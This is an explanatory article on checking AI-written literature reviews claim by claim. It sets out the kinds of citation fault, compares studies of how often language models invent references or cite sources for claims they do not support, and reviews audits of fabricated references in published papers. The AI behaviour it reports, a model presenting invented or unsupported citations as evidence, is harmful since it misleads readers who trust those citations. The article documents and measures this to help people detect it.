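# Checking AI-written literature reviews and research reports claim by claim

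## What can be wrong with a citation in an AI-written report?

Claim-by-claim checking means splitting a report into its separate statements and comparing each one with the evidence behind it. Language models, programs that write by predicting one word or part of a word at a time, now produce literature reviews, medical summaries, legal briefs and research reports with dozens of citations. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) observe in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* that users treat these citations as evidence. A reader can only learn whether the citations deserve that trust by looking up the sources.

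Citation errors were a problem before AI. *GhostCite* (2026) reports that early studies of academic publishing found wrong authors, years and page numbers, and even sources that did not exist, mostly because of carelessness. Language models added another cause because they can generate a well-formed reference to a work that nobody wrote.

A claim is a statement in a report that a checker can judge true or false against evidence. A claim-source pair is one claim and one source cited for it. An existence check establishes whether the cited work exists and matches the bibliographic details in the citation, and a support check establishes whether the work backs the claim.

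### Three ways to produce a cited text

The simplest system is a language model that writes from what it retained in training, with no access to a library or the web. References follow a rigid template of authors, year, title and journal, and *GhostCite* traces made-up references to how easily a model can reproduce that template, whether or not the parts belong together. Sometimes the result is a real reference. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports earlier research in which accuracy was higher for papers that had been cited more often, which suggests that models memorise the references that appear most often in their training data. Even when a reference is correct, the model has recalled it without opening the paper.

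A search-augmented model can run web searches while it answers, but a search doesn't open the pages it finds. OpenAI's developer documentation lists running a search, opening a page and looking for text within a page as three separate actions, and the model may decide not to search at all. According to *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a search typically returns a list of titles, web addresses and short snippets. The model gets the page itself only by fetching it, so it can cite a page after seeing only a snippet.

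A deep research agent searches in many steps and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI launched one in February 2025 and promised in *Introducing deep research* (2025) that it would draw on hundreds of online sources. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which the agent plans smaller questions, retrieves and reads sources, updates its notes, and repeats these steps until it has enough for a report.

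Often several models share this work. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined three open-source systems that divide it in much the same way. A "searcher" condenses web pages, a "researcher" turns the condensed text into notes with citations, and an "orchestrator" assembles the report. They compare the process to the telephone game, in which a whispered message changes as it passes along a line of children. The model that writes the final sentence may have had only notes on a summary of the page it cites. Yu and colleagues add that when an agent lacks evidence for a paragraph in the report's outline, it may write the paragraph from memory, and is then no better informed than a model with no web access.

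So only search-augmented models and deep research agents can have opened the sources they cite, and even they may not have. OpenAI's search tool records each page the model opens, and developers can request a list of all the addresses it consulted, which is often longer than the list it cites. Reports from ChatGPT's deep research mode come with a list of sources and an activity history, according to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*. These records can show that the software opened a page, but not that the sentence citing the page reflects what is on it.

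### Identifiers and databases

Many references carry a digital object identifier, or DOI, a permanent code for a work. The code consists of a prefix belonging to the registrant (for an article, usually the publisher), a slash, and a suffix that the registrant chooses. Entering a DOI into the resolver, a free web service, leads to the work's current address even if the publisher has moved it, as Dublin Core's *Digital Object Identifier* explains. The system dates from 1998 and covers objects of any type, according to ISO's *Information and documentation — Digital object identifier system*, the international standard for it. Datasets and software have DOIs too, so a DOI doesn't show that experts reviewed the work. The DOI Foundation's *The Identifier* notes that "Persistence is a function of organizations, not of technology," and a genuine DOI can lead to a dead page if its owner neglects the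 record.

Bibliographic databases list each work's authors, title, year, journal, identifiers and often its abstract. Crossref, one of the agencies that register DOIs, keeps the details that publishers submit at registration. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar are free indexes that cover many disciplines. PubMed, run by the US National Library of Medicine, covers biomedicine and gives each record a PubMed ID (PMID). It held more than 37 million citations and abstracts in January 2025, according to Meador on the help pages of the MD Anderson Cancer Center's library. PubMed does not contain the full articles, though many records link to them. A PubMed record can therefore confirm that an article exists, but checking a figure that appears only in one of the article's tables requires the full text.

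No database is complete. Books, theses, government reports and court judgments often have no DOI and are missing from all four of these databases, so a failed search in one place is a reason to search elsewhere.

### The faults, in the order a checker meets them

Researchers often call a false statement or reference from a language model a "hallucination". In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out that, for citations, the word covers several different faults: wrong details in a reference to a real publication, references that match no publication, and real sources cited for content they do not contain. The distinction matters because checkers find each fault in a different place.

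| Fault | What the checker must open | What skill it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The work does not exist (fabricated reference) | The DOI resolver and more than one database | Patience, but no knowledge of the subject |
| The work exists but the reference has wrong details (metadata error) | The database record or the work's first page | Patience, and some judgement about near-matches |
| The work is real but does not support the claim (misattribution) | The full text, at the passage or table in question | The ability to read papers in that field |
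| The work supports the claim but is itself wrong, outdated or retracted | Retraction notices, later studies, reviews | Knowledge of the field |
| The claim has no citation | Whatever the checker can find | Knowledge of the field and skill at searching |

These problems are ordered roughly from least to most work to check. The early steps also depend on one another, since a checker has to find a paper before reading it. A missing citation is visible at first reading, but it comes last because settling the uncited claim takes the most work.

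This example sentence is invented, as are the researchers and trials it cites: "Thirty minutes of walking a day lowers systolic blood pressure by 9 points in adults with mild hypertension, according to Marsden and Oyelaran (2019) and Brandt and Ilves (2021), and so does as much as a first-line drug." (Systolic pressure is the higher of the two numbers in a blood pressure reading.) The report's reference list gives a title, journal and DOI for both trials. The sentence makes two claims. The first, that walking lowers blood pressure by 9 points, has two sources and so makes two claim-source pairs. The second, that walking does as much as a first-line drug, has no source.

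The checker starts with the Marsden and Oyelaran reference. The DOI returns an error, but a typo could cause that, so the checker searches for the title in Crossref and PubMed, tries the two surnames together, and looks through the journal's 2019 issues. The journal exists, but the checker can't find the article. This is typical of the patterns in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026), which include real journals paired with titles they never published, surnames from the right field recombined into new author teams, DOIs that are well formed but invalid, and titles that nearly copy a real one. Each element looks right in isolation, so exposing these errors requires searching for the combination, not just proofreading the format of the reference list. The first reference is fabricated, which leaves the claim with one source.

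The errors in the Brandt and Ilves citation are less serious. Its DOI leads to an article with the right title in the right journal, but the article appeared in 2020 and has a third author. The checker can correct metadata errors like these. Liu and colleagues used a similar rule to match chatbot citations to clinical studies. They accepted a trial name, an author and year, a title, a DOI or a PMID if it led to one specific study, even if the volume number was wrong. The checker still needs to read the page the DOI leads to, because a working DOI can belong to a different paper.

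Researchers distinguish metadata errors from fabrications in different ways. *CiteCheck* (2026) sorts references into exact matches, minor corruptions of the details and major fabrications. The test set in *CiteAudit* (2026) consists of real references with one or more altered fields, all labelled hallucinated, even when only the year has changed. Brandt and Ilves (2021) is a hallucinated citation by that standard but a valid match with a minor error by the rule of Liu and colleagues. Rates of "hallucinated citations" from two studies may therefore measure different things.

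The support check comes next, and it requires the full article. Suppose the abstract says that walking lowered blood pressure, and a table inside gives the drop as 4 points for all participants and 9 for the subgroup who also took medication. If the report says that walking lowered blood pressure by 9 points and doesn't mention the medication, the article does not support that sentence, even though it is real and on the right subject. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) lists such errors from a pilot study of real failures in deep research reports. They include reversing cause and effect, merging separate facts into one misleading claim, stretching a finding beyond its domain and dropping a qualifier, as in this example. The checker doesn't need to be a cardiologist to find the dropped qualifier, but does need to know how to read a results table and why a subgroup's result can't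 stand in for the whole trial's.

Suppose instead that the article did report 9 points for everyone. The claim-source pair then passes, but the claim may still be wrong. Larger trials may have since found a smaller effect, or the journal may have retracted (formally withdrawn) the article. A retraction is easy to find because the publisher posts a notice and PubMed marks the record. Other problems are harder to find because nothing in the article reveals them. Huang and colleagues object that checking a claim against its citation alone confuses "supported by a text" with "supported by scientific consensus", and so misses sources that are outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. They propose comparing the claim with the wider literature, which takes much more work than reading one paper.

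The remaining claim, the comparison with a first-line drug, has no citation, so a procedure that starts from the reference list will miss it. The checker must find a source and decide whether it is good enough. The claim may once have had a source. Hirsch and colleagues distinguish output that is faithful to cited notes but has lost every citation from output that has kept only some of the necessary citations. In both cases, the missing source is in the agent's working files, where the reader can't see it.

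What counts as uncited also depends on convention. The software in *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, while a stricter reader would say that those sentences have no source. Conventions also differ for sentences whose parts would get different labels. Huang and colleagues give such a sentence the label of its worst part, so if nobody could confirm the drug comparison, the whole example would count as inconclusive even if a source fully supported the claim about walking.

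### A working link and a true claim

A report can be wrong throughout even if every link works. Onweller and colleagues separate three tests of increasing difficulty. The first checks only whether the web address returns a readable page. The second checks whether the page is about the same topic as the claim, by giving a language model the first 5,000 characters of the page. The third checks whether the page supports the specific facts, numbers and dates in the claim. With the 4-point table, Brandt and Ilves passes the first two tests and fails the third.

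Onweller and colleagues call the third test "Fact Check", a name that slightly overstates what it does. The test only compares a sentence with the cited page, so a sentence that repeats a mistake on the page passes.

A dead link also does not make a claim false, or even show that the source was invented. Rao and colleagues use the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, to sort dead links into two groups. If the archive holds a copy, the page once existed and they call the link stale. If it holds none, they call the link hallucinated, though they acknowledge that the archive did not save every page. They set aside pages that block automated visitors, because nearly all of these loaded when they tried them in a real browser. Even a fabricated reference does not show that the claim is false. Walking might lower blood pressure by 9 points even though Marsden and Oyelaran never ran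 a trial, but the citation gives the reader no reason to believe it.

### Sensitivity and specificity

A person or program checking references can miss a faulty one or mark a sound one as faulty (a false flag), and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors. Sensitivity is the share of faulty references that the checker finds, and specificity is the share of sound references that the checker doesn't flag.

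Suppose 10 references in a list of 100 are faulty, and a checker flags 8 of those 10 along with 9 of the 90 sound ones. Its sensitivity is 80% (8 of 10) and its specificity is 90% (81 of 90), yet more than half of its 17 flags are false. If 50 of the 100 references were faulty, the same checker would on average flag 40 of them and 5 sound ones, so 8 in 9 flags would be right. The share of flags that are right therefore depends on how common faults are, which neither sensitivity nor specificity measures.

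A useless program can also score 100% on either figure alone, since flagging every reference gives perfect sensitivity and flagging none gives perfect specificity. Systematic reviews, in which researchers screen thousands of search results for relevant studies, use the same terms. There, sensitivity is the share of relevant studies that the screener finds, and specificity is the share of irrelevant studies that the screener leaves out.

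## How often do language models invent references?

Researchers measure how often a model invents references by asking it for some, searching for each one and counting those that match no real work. Published rates range from about 14% to about 95% of references. Much of the variation comes from differences between the experiments, so each result below appears with its model, task and counting rule.

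### Essays and literature reviews, 2023 to 2025

Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT in April 2023. They told each model to act as an academic researcher and write papers of about 2,000 words with at least five scholarly sources each. Each model wrote on the same 42 topics, which were typical of first-year university essays, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge and the health effects of e-cigarettes. The resulting 84 papers cited 636 works. Walters and Wilder accepted a reference as real if its title and authors matched or nearly matched an actual work, even when the journal was wrong. They also looked through the journal issue where an article should have appeared before calling it fabricated.

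By this rule, 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. Of the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had errors, most often in the year or in the volume, issue and page numbers. GPT-3.5 invented 73% of the journal articles it cited but only 23% of the books. GPT-4 invented only 18% of its articles but 70% of its book chapters, though it cited just 23 chapters. A web link was no sign that a reference was real, since GPT-3.5 attached one to 18% of its invented references and only 5% of its real ones.

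*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* describes a narrower task that Chelli and colleagues set in 2024. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard for studies that met the inclusion criteria of 11 systematic reviews in orthopaedic surgery and related fields. They counted a reference as hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong. Rao and colleagues report that the rates ranged from 28.6% for GPT-4 to 91.4% for Bard.

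Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, tested whether fabrication varies by topic within a single field. In June 2025 they had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental health, each with at least 20 citations. The reviews covered three disorders, ranging from major depression, which is heavily studied, to body dysmorphic disorder (a preoccupation with imagined or slight flaws in one's appearance), which is little studied. Each disorder had one general overview and one review of treatments delivered by app or internet. Their counting rule was close to Walters and Wilder's.

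| Disorder | Fabricated, general review | Fabricated, digital treatments | Fabricated, both reviews | Real references with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 4 of 68 (6%) | 41 of 64 (64%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 17 of 60 (28%) | 26 of 43 (60%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 14 of 48 (29%) | 10 of 34 (29%) |
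| All | 17 of 102 (17%) | 18 of 74 (24%) | 35 of 176 (20%) | 77 of 141 (55%) |

GPT-4o invented far fewer references on depression than on the other two disorders. Narrower questions came with more fabrication for binge eating disorder and slightly less for body dysmorphic disorder, but the overall difference was small and could be due to chance. Each combination of disorder and question was tested with only one generated review, so a second run might have given different results.

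Anyone quoting this paper should use its table of results, because the abstract and discussion section disagree with it. For body dysmorphic disorder, the abstract gives 20 of 34 references as error-free, but the table gives 10. The discussion section reports errors in 77 of the real references, but 64 had errors and 77 had none. The abstract also gives the fabricated or inaccurate share as nearly two-thirds, which is consistent with using 77 instead of 64. The table gives 99 of 176, or 56%.

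GPT-4o supplied DOIs for 33 of the 35 invented references, and 21 of those DOIs led to real articles on other subjects.

GPT-4 invented 18% of its references in 2023, and GPT-4o invented 20% in 2025. These figures can't show whether the models improved, because Walters and Wilder asked GPT-4 for at least five sources on popular topics, while Linardon and colleagues asked GPT-4o for at least 20 on specialist ones.

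### One prompt for thirteen models

*GhostCite* gave the same prompt to 13 models, each from a different developer, which made the models easier to compare. The prompt named a field of computer science and a representative paper, and asked for 10, 20 or 30 related references. The models returned about 332,000 usable references across 40 fields. Software then searched for each title in DBLP (an index of computer science publications), Google Scholar and the wider web. A reference counted as invalid if the search found no title more than 90% similar to its own, a threshold that allows a long title to differ by a word or two.

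Half of the references were invalid. DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 had the lowest rate, 14.2%, followed by GLM-4.5 (21.3%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (21.8%). The rate was 50.9% for GPT-5, 59.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. The researchers checked 400 of the invalid references by hand and agreed with the software on 392.

The prompt required an exact number of references and ruled out an empty list, explanations and apologies. A model that was asked for 30 references but could recall only 12 suitable papers had to invent the other 18 or disobey. A person who asks a chatbot for "some papers on this" doesn't apply that pressure. But if the quota were the main cause, requests for 30 references should have produced higher rates of invented references than requests for 10, and the researchers found no consistent difference. They call their rates a controlled baseline and warn against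 reading them as estimates of everyday use.

### Why the rates differ so much

| Experiment | Models | Task | What counted as invented | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, April 2023 | Short papers on general topics | No work with a similar title and authors | 55% and 18% |
| Chelli and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard, published 2024 | Studies for medical systematic reviews | Two of title, first author and year wrong | 29% to 91% |
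| Linardon and colleagues | GPT-4o, June 2025 | Literature reviews on mental health | No work with a similar title and authors | 20% |
| *GhostCite* | 13 models released December 2024 to September 2025 | Lists of computer science references | No title more than 90% similar | 14% to 95% |

The same reference can count as valid under one study's rules and invalid under another's. If a model gives the exact title of a real paper but the wrong authors and year, *GhostCite* counts the reference as valid because it checks only the title. Chelli and colleagues would call it hallucinated, and Walters and Wilder would probably find no match for the authors and call it fabricated. If the authors are right but the title is loosely reworded, *GhostCite* could count the reference as invalid, while Walters and Wilder could count it as a real work with an error.

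Models differ greatly in how often they invent references. *GhostCite* gave every model the same prompt and counted invented references by the same rule, so differences in definition can't explain the spread in its results. Newer models don't always invent fewer references. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, three months after Claude Sonnet 4, and invented them more than twice as often.

The rate also varies by subject. Averaged over the 13 models, it was 29% in computational linguistics and 80% in digital libraries. DeepSeek's model ranged from 2.6% in computer vision to 52.5% in a catch-all category for other computer science. Grok 4 Fast's rate of 100% in artificial intelligence seems to come from the prompt, because the model mostly combined pieces of the example papers it had received.

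### Where invented references come from

A language model predicts a reference piece by piece, like any other text. Asked for a study of body dysmorphic disorder, it is likely to produce the surname of someone who publishes on the subject, a plausible co-author, a recent year, a title made of the field's usual phrases and a journal that publishes such work. If a real reference appeared many times in the training data, the most likely piece at each step is the correct one, and the model reproduces the reference. If it appeared rarely or never, the model combines pieces of many different references into an invented one. The model does not check the result against a library catalogue as part of this process, so invented references read as fluently as real ones.

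Prediction alone can produce correct references, because a reference's exact wording becomes the likeliest continuation after enough repetitions in the training data. Walters and Wilder doubted that prediction was the full explanation. They argued that if ChatGPT relied only on prediction, one might expect all its references to be wrong, so the software may try to recognise bibliographic text and copy it exactly.

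The evidence on which references are correct fits that account. *GhostCite* repeated the same request and found that real papers recurred much more consistently than invented ones. On a scale where 0 means that no title recurs, the highest average for any model was 0.58 for real references and 0.23 for invented ones. The titles that recurred most were famous works in each field, such as "A Mathematical Theory of Communication" in information theory. The share of invalid references also rose with the year printed in the reference, from 28% for 2000 to 99% for 2025. Recent papers have had less time to be mentioned elsewhere, and some appeared after a model's training data ended.

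Two other experiments measured the effect of popularity more directly. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* reports that Niimi (2025) found a correlation of 0.75 between the accuracy of a reference and the logarithm of the paper's citation count, with memorisation starting at around 1,000 citations. Rao and colleagues describe a larger test by Algaba and colleagues (2025), who had GPT-4o generate 274,000 references for 10,000 papers. Only 40–50% of the references existed, and about nine in ten of those were among the most-cited tenth of papers in their field. A reference list that a model writes from memory may therefore underrepresent little-known studies, even after a checker has removed every invented reference.

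### Does web search solve the problem?

If models invent references because they can't recall real ones, letting them search for references should help. A 2025 study by Wu and colleagues supported this for medical questions. According to Rao and colleagues' summary of the study, models without web access gave valid web addresses only 40–70% of the time, while models with search invented none.

*GhostCite* found no such benefit. With online search switched on, the average rate of invalid references rose from 52.7% to 54.8%, and GPT-5's rose from 42.5% to 59.0%. But the researchers reached the models through a reseller's interface, which may not have included each developer's full search tool. They also switched on step-by-step reasoning with search, so the test can't isolate the effect of search.

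Two studies from 2026 tested models with their developers' own search tools. Those models have since been succeeded by newer ones, and the rates apply only to the versions tested. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author (or both authors, if there were two) of 931 real papers in artificial intelligence, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. They asked for each reference in BibTeX, a text format that stores the author, title, year and other details in separate fields. Since every paper existed and the model already had its title, this tests how well models copy details and can't show how often they would invent a whole work while writing a review.

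The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were right in every field. Many of the faults were mild. Of all fields, 10.1% were missing, 1.8% had invented content, and 1.0% had details from another paper or another version. About two-thirds of the faulty entries had only one or two wrong or missing fields. However, the scoring checked only the first author's surname. When the researchers required every surname to match, the share of correct author fields fell from 90.7% to 79.6%.

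Accuracy depended heavily on how well known the paper was:

| Group of papers | Fields right, all models | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly cited, 2010–2022 | 92.7% | 91.7% | 93.4% | 93.1% |
| Rarely cited, 2015–2025 | 82.0% | 81.4% | 77.8% | 86.8% |
| Recent, 2025–2026 | 65.0% | 56.9% | 54.7% | 83.4% |

Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the 27.7-point gap between highly cited and recent papers to models relying heavily on memory even when they can search. The models searched for more than 97% of the recent papers, so failure to search isn't the reason. But recent papers are also harder to find, because search engines and databases take time to index them. In one of the researchers' own checks, GPT-5 got 59.7% of fields right for artificial intelligence papers from 2025 and 34.6% for those from 2026. Its training data predates both years, so memory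 can't explain the drop, which suggests that the difficulty of finding recent papers matters. The search tools don't reveal whether a model copied a detail from a page or filled it in from memory, so the study can't measure how much each cause contributes. But Gemini's drop of only 9.7 points shows that better results were possible with the search tools of the time.

### Links that lead nowhere

The other 2026 study, by Rao and colleagues, checked the links in answers to 100 research questions in Chinese and English. Another group had collected the answers from eight search-augmented models and two deep research agents. Between 3.0% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 13.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode) of each system's links were hallucinated, meaning dead and absent from the Wayback Machine. In total, 5.4% to 18.5% of each system's links were dead, whether hallucinated or stale.

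Together, the two deep research agents had a higher rate of hallucinated links than the search-augmented models, 10.7% against 4.8%. Rao and colleagues suggest that errors compound over many steps of searching and writing. However, Gemini's agent supplied nearly three-quarters of the deep research links, so it dominates the group's average. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than any of the four OpenAI search models in the study (5.4% to 8.8%). With only two agents and such different results, the study doesn't establish that deep research itself produces more hallucinated links.

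Rao and colleagues also put questions from 32 academic and professional fields to three newer models. Dead links made up 9.4% of all links for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude's share reached 17.4% in medicine. For these three models, the links came from the search tools' records, which can include pages that a model consulted but never cited. The figures therefore partly reflect how up to date each search index was.

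Gaps in the Wayback Machine's archive raise the paper's hallucination rates. If a real page disappears before the archive saves it, the method finds no copy and counts the link as hallucinated. The paper calls its rates conservative lower bounds, partly because it says gaps could make an invented address look stale. But an invented address can pass as stale only if the archive holds a copy of something at that address, such as a standard error page, and Rao and colleagues think this is rare. The method also raises the rates by treating failed connections as dead links, although about a fifth of a sample of them opened normally in a real browser.

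Rao and colleagues had better grounds for not counting pages that refused automated visitors as dead. They report that 99.7% of a sample of these were "not dead" in a real browser. But only 16% showed the page itself, while 84% showed a paywall or a check for robots. A publisher's site may show the same barrier for an address that never existed, so this group could include some invented links. The 3–13% range is therefore a rough estimate that could be too high or too low, and nobody has measured how large the errors are.

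### Correcting references by looking them up

Both studies also tested a remedy. Rao and Callison-Burch wrote clibib, a program that takes a DOI, web address or title and fetches the matching record through the servers of Zotero, a free reference manager. The record comes from databases such as Crossref and PubMed, and no language model rewrites it.

Their results depended on how they combined the program with the model. When GPT-5 and Claude could call clibib while composing an entry, the share of correct fields rose from 80.9% to 85.3%, but 4.8% of the fields that had been right became wrong or went missing. A two-step version worked better. The model wrote its entry, clibib fetched the record, and the model then merged the two as a separate task. Across all three models, correct fields rose from 83.6% to 91.5% and fully correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3%, while only 0.8% of correct fields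 got worse.

The two-step test looked up each paper by its web address or DOI, taken from the benchmark's records. Users often don't have these, and anyone who has the right DOI can fetch the publisher's record without a language model. In the one-step version, which is closer to ordinary use, the model had to find the paper itself, and accuracy on recent papers rose only from 55.8% to 60.4%.

The test may also favour clibib because many of the "correct" answers came from the same Zotero servers that clibib uses. The researchers reply that the gain was larger (9.8 points) in the three fields where they had compared those answers with other databases. This only partly addresses the concern, because the other database they used for quantum computing contained only 22 of the 250 papers in that field.

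To reduce dead links, Rao and colleagues tested urlhealth, a program that tries each link and, if the page is missing, looks for a copy in the Wayback Machine. They let three models use it to check and replace their own links while answering 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

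These final rates are probably too low. urlhealth labels a link "unknown" unless the page loads or the site reports it as missing. It gave that label to 10% of Gemini's links and about 20% of those from the other two models. In a browser test of unknown links from the earlier part of the study, 11% were dead. If the same share is dead here, the true rates are one to two percentage points higher. The paper's table lists 2.4% of GPT-5.1's links as dead or probably hallucinated, four times the figure in the text, perhaps because the table includes links that the model later replaced.

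Even so, the improvement is large, and the program is simple enough to add to most systems. However, it needs a capable model. In a preliminary test with the smaller GPT-5-nano, 7.5% of the links in the final answers were still dead. The model ran the checks but kept proposing links that urlhealth had already flagged, sometimes for as many as 14 rounds.

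## How many invented references reach published work?

Published papers should contain far fewer invented references than the model outputs in the experiments above, because people still find many references themselves and authors, reviewers and editors can remove fakes before publication. In 2026, two research teams each used about 2.5 million papers to measure how many remain. One team found 4,046 fabricated references in three years of biomedical papers. The other estimated that about 147,000 had entered four archives in 2025.

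### Finding fakes one at a time

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues published *Fabricated citations* in The Lancet in May 2026. They audited papers from January 2023 to mid-February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of full articles. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the procedure. The papers had 126 million references in a structured format, and the team checked 97.1 million of them. Software used each one's identifier to fetch a record from PubMed or Crossref, then compared the record with the details printed in the paper.

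When the two disagreed, filters set aside harmless differences such as abbreviated titles. The software then searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team counted a reference as fabricated if its title was in none of the four databases, and otherwise recorded the wrong identifier as an ordinary error in a real reference.

Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, or about one in 24,000 of the references checked and one in 880 of the papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the number of fabricated references as 4,406, which looks like a mistake.

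| | 2023 | 2025 | First seven weeks of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with at least one fabricated reference | 1 in 2,828 | 1 in 458 | 1 in 277 |
| Fabricated references per 10,000 papers | about 4 | 51.3 (end of year) | 56.9 |

The twelvefold rise often mentioned in news reports refers to the second row, from 2023 to the end of 2025. The share of papers affected rose about tenfold from 2023 to early 2026. The average number of invented references per affected paper also rose, from about 1.1 to about 1.6.

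Review articles had a "fabrication rate" of 16.7 per 10,000 papers, against 10.6 for other papers. These rates probably count affected papers rather than fabricated references. Across the whole audit, 11.4 papers per 10,000 were affected, which lies between the two rates. There were 16.4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which would fit as the overall rate only if nearly all the papers were reviews.

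The team put the system's precision at 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 references may be real. Precision does not measure how many fakes the system missed. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews, told Retraction Watch that the team had validated the method on 500 records but that the letter lacked "considerable details" about how it worked.

### Estimating the total

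Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, counted references whose titles matched no known work and measured how much that count had grown since language models became popular. They didn't try to prove that any particular reference was invented. Their 111 million references came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which hold preprints (papers posted before peer review), and from a random tenth of the PubMed Central papers published since 2020.

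Software first looked up each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found 95.1%. GPT-4o-mini then removed entries that didn't cite academic work and cleaned up titles that the software had misread, which reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%. Finally, the researchers searched Google Scholar and accepted a reference if they found a clear match or several papers that had cited the same title.

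Some real references fail all these steps because of a garbled title or an obscure journal. The share of references that failed was fairly stable from 2020 to late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues treated it as the normal error rate. They attribute the excess since then to language models.

| Archive | Main subjects | Excess unmatched, August 2025 | Estimated number that month | References that month, implied by the two figures |
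|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computer science | 0.39% | 3,353 | 860,000 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 | 230,000 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 1.91% | 767 | 40,000 |
| PubMed Central | Biomedicine | 0.27% | 8,140 | 3 million |

The estimate of 146,932 for 2025 assumes that these trends continued to the end of the year. PubMed Central accounts for nearly two-thirds of the August total, but its figure must be scaled up from the one-tenth sample, which held only 19 million references for the whole period since 2020. The SSRN rate is the highest but seems to be based on far fewer references than the others.

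### Why the two audits disagree

Topaz's team classed 0.004% of the references it checked in PubMed Central as fabricated. Zhao and colleagues' rate for the same archive in August 2025 is about 65 times as high. Timing explains some of the gap, because Topaz's figure averages over three years and most of the fakes appeared late in that period. At the end of 2025, his team found 51.3 fakes per 10,000 papers. With about 39 references checked per paper, that is 0.013% of references, and Zhao's rate is still about 20 times as high.

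The main reason is probably that Topaz's team started from identifiers. An invented work has no identifier of its own, so a fake could enter the audit only if someone had attached a real work's identifier to it. Language models often do this, as GPT-4o did in the experiment by Linardon and colleagues. But a reader commenting under Retraction Watch's article argues that publishers and PubMed Central add many of the identifiers themselves, by matching references to databases. If the matching software finds no such work, it should add no identifier, and the audit then misses the fake. The same reader suspects that the most blatant fakes are among the 23% of references that the team didn't check. If a little over 1% of those were fake in late 2025, they would account for the whole gap.

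Zhao and colleagues' method has the opposite weakness. Anything new that leaves titles unmatched raises their estimate, whether or not a model invented the work. For example, if a model reworded a real paper's title, the reference could count towards the excess, while Topaz's software might recognise the paper from its identifier. The estimate also depends on ordinary errors staying as common as they were before 2023. The evidence for that is fairly good. The unmatched share was stable for almost three years and then rose in all four archives, which cover different subjects and supply references in different formats.

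A smaller check by Nature's news team suggests that Topaz's count is well below the true number. For *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), the team worked with Grounded AI, which sells citation-checking software. The software ranked more than 4,000 publications from 2025, from five large publishers and all subjects, by how suspicious their references looked. Reporters checked the top 100 by hand and found that 65 cited at least one work that didn't seem to exist, 22 had only real references and 13 were unclear.

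That is 1.6% of the sample, or about one publication in 62, compared with Topaz's one in 458 for the same year. The true share is probably higher, because the software rated a few hundred more publications as having some risk of invented references, and nobody checked those by hand. Naddaf and Quill extrapolate to more than 110,000 affected publications in 2025, which assumes that other publishers worldwide resemble these five.

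Both large audits also miss some fakes because Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists. Once a few papers have cited an invented work, a search for its title can return a result, and either team might then accept the work as real. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries.

### Computer science conferences

Audits of a single field can check suspicious references by hand. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language technology. They looked only at references that mentioned these conferences or arXiv, because good databases exist for both. Software found no close match for 4,104 cited titles in 2,950 papers. The researchers then checked the flagged references in each of those papers until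 they found an invented one or had checked them all.

They confirmed invented references in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). The rate at EMNLP 2025, the most recent meeting, was 3.7%. At the 2025 meetings of NAACL and ACL, about half of the affected papers came from workshops, but at EMNLP nearly 70% were in the main programme or its companion volume, Findings.

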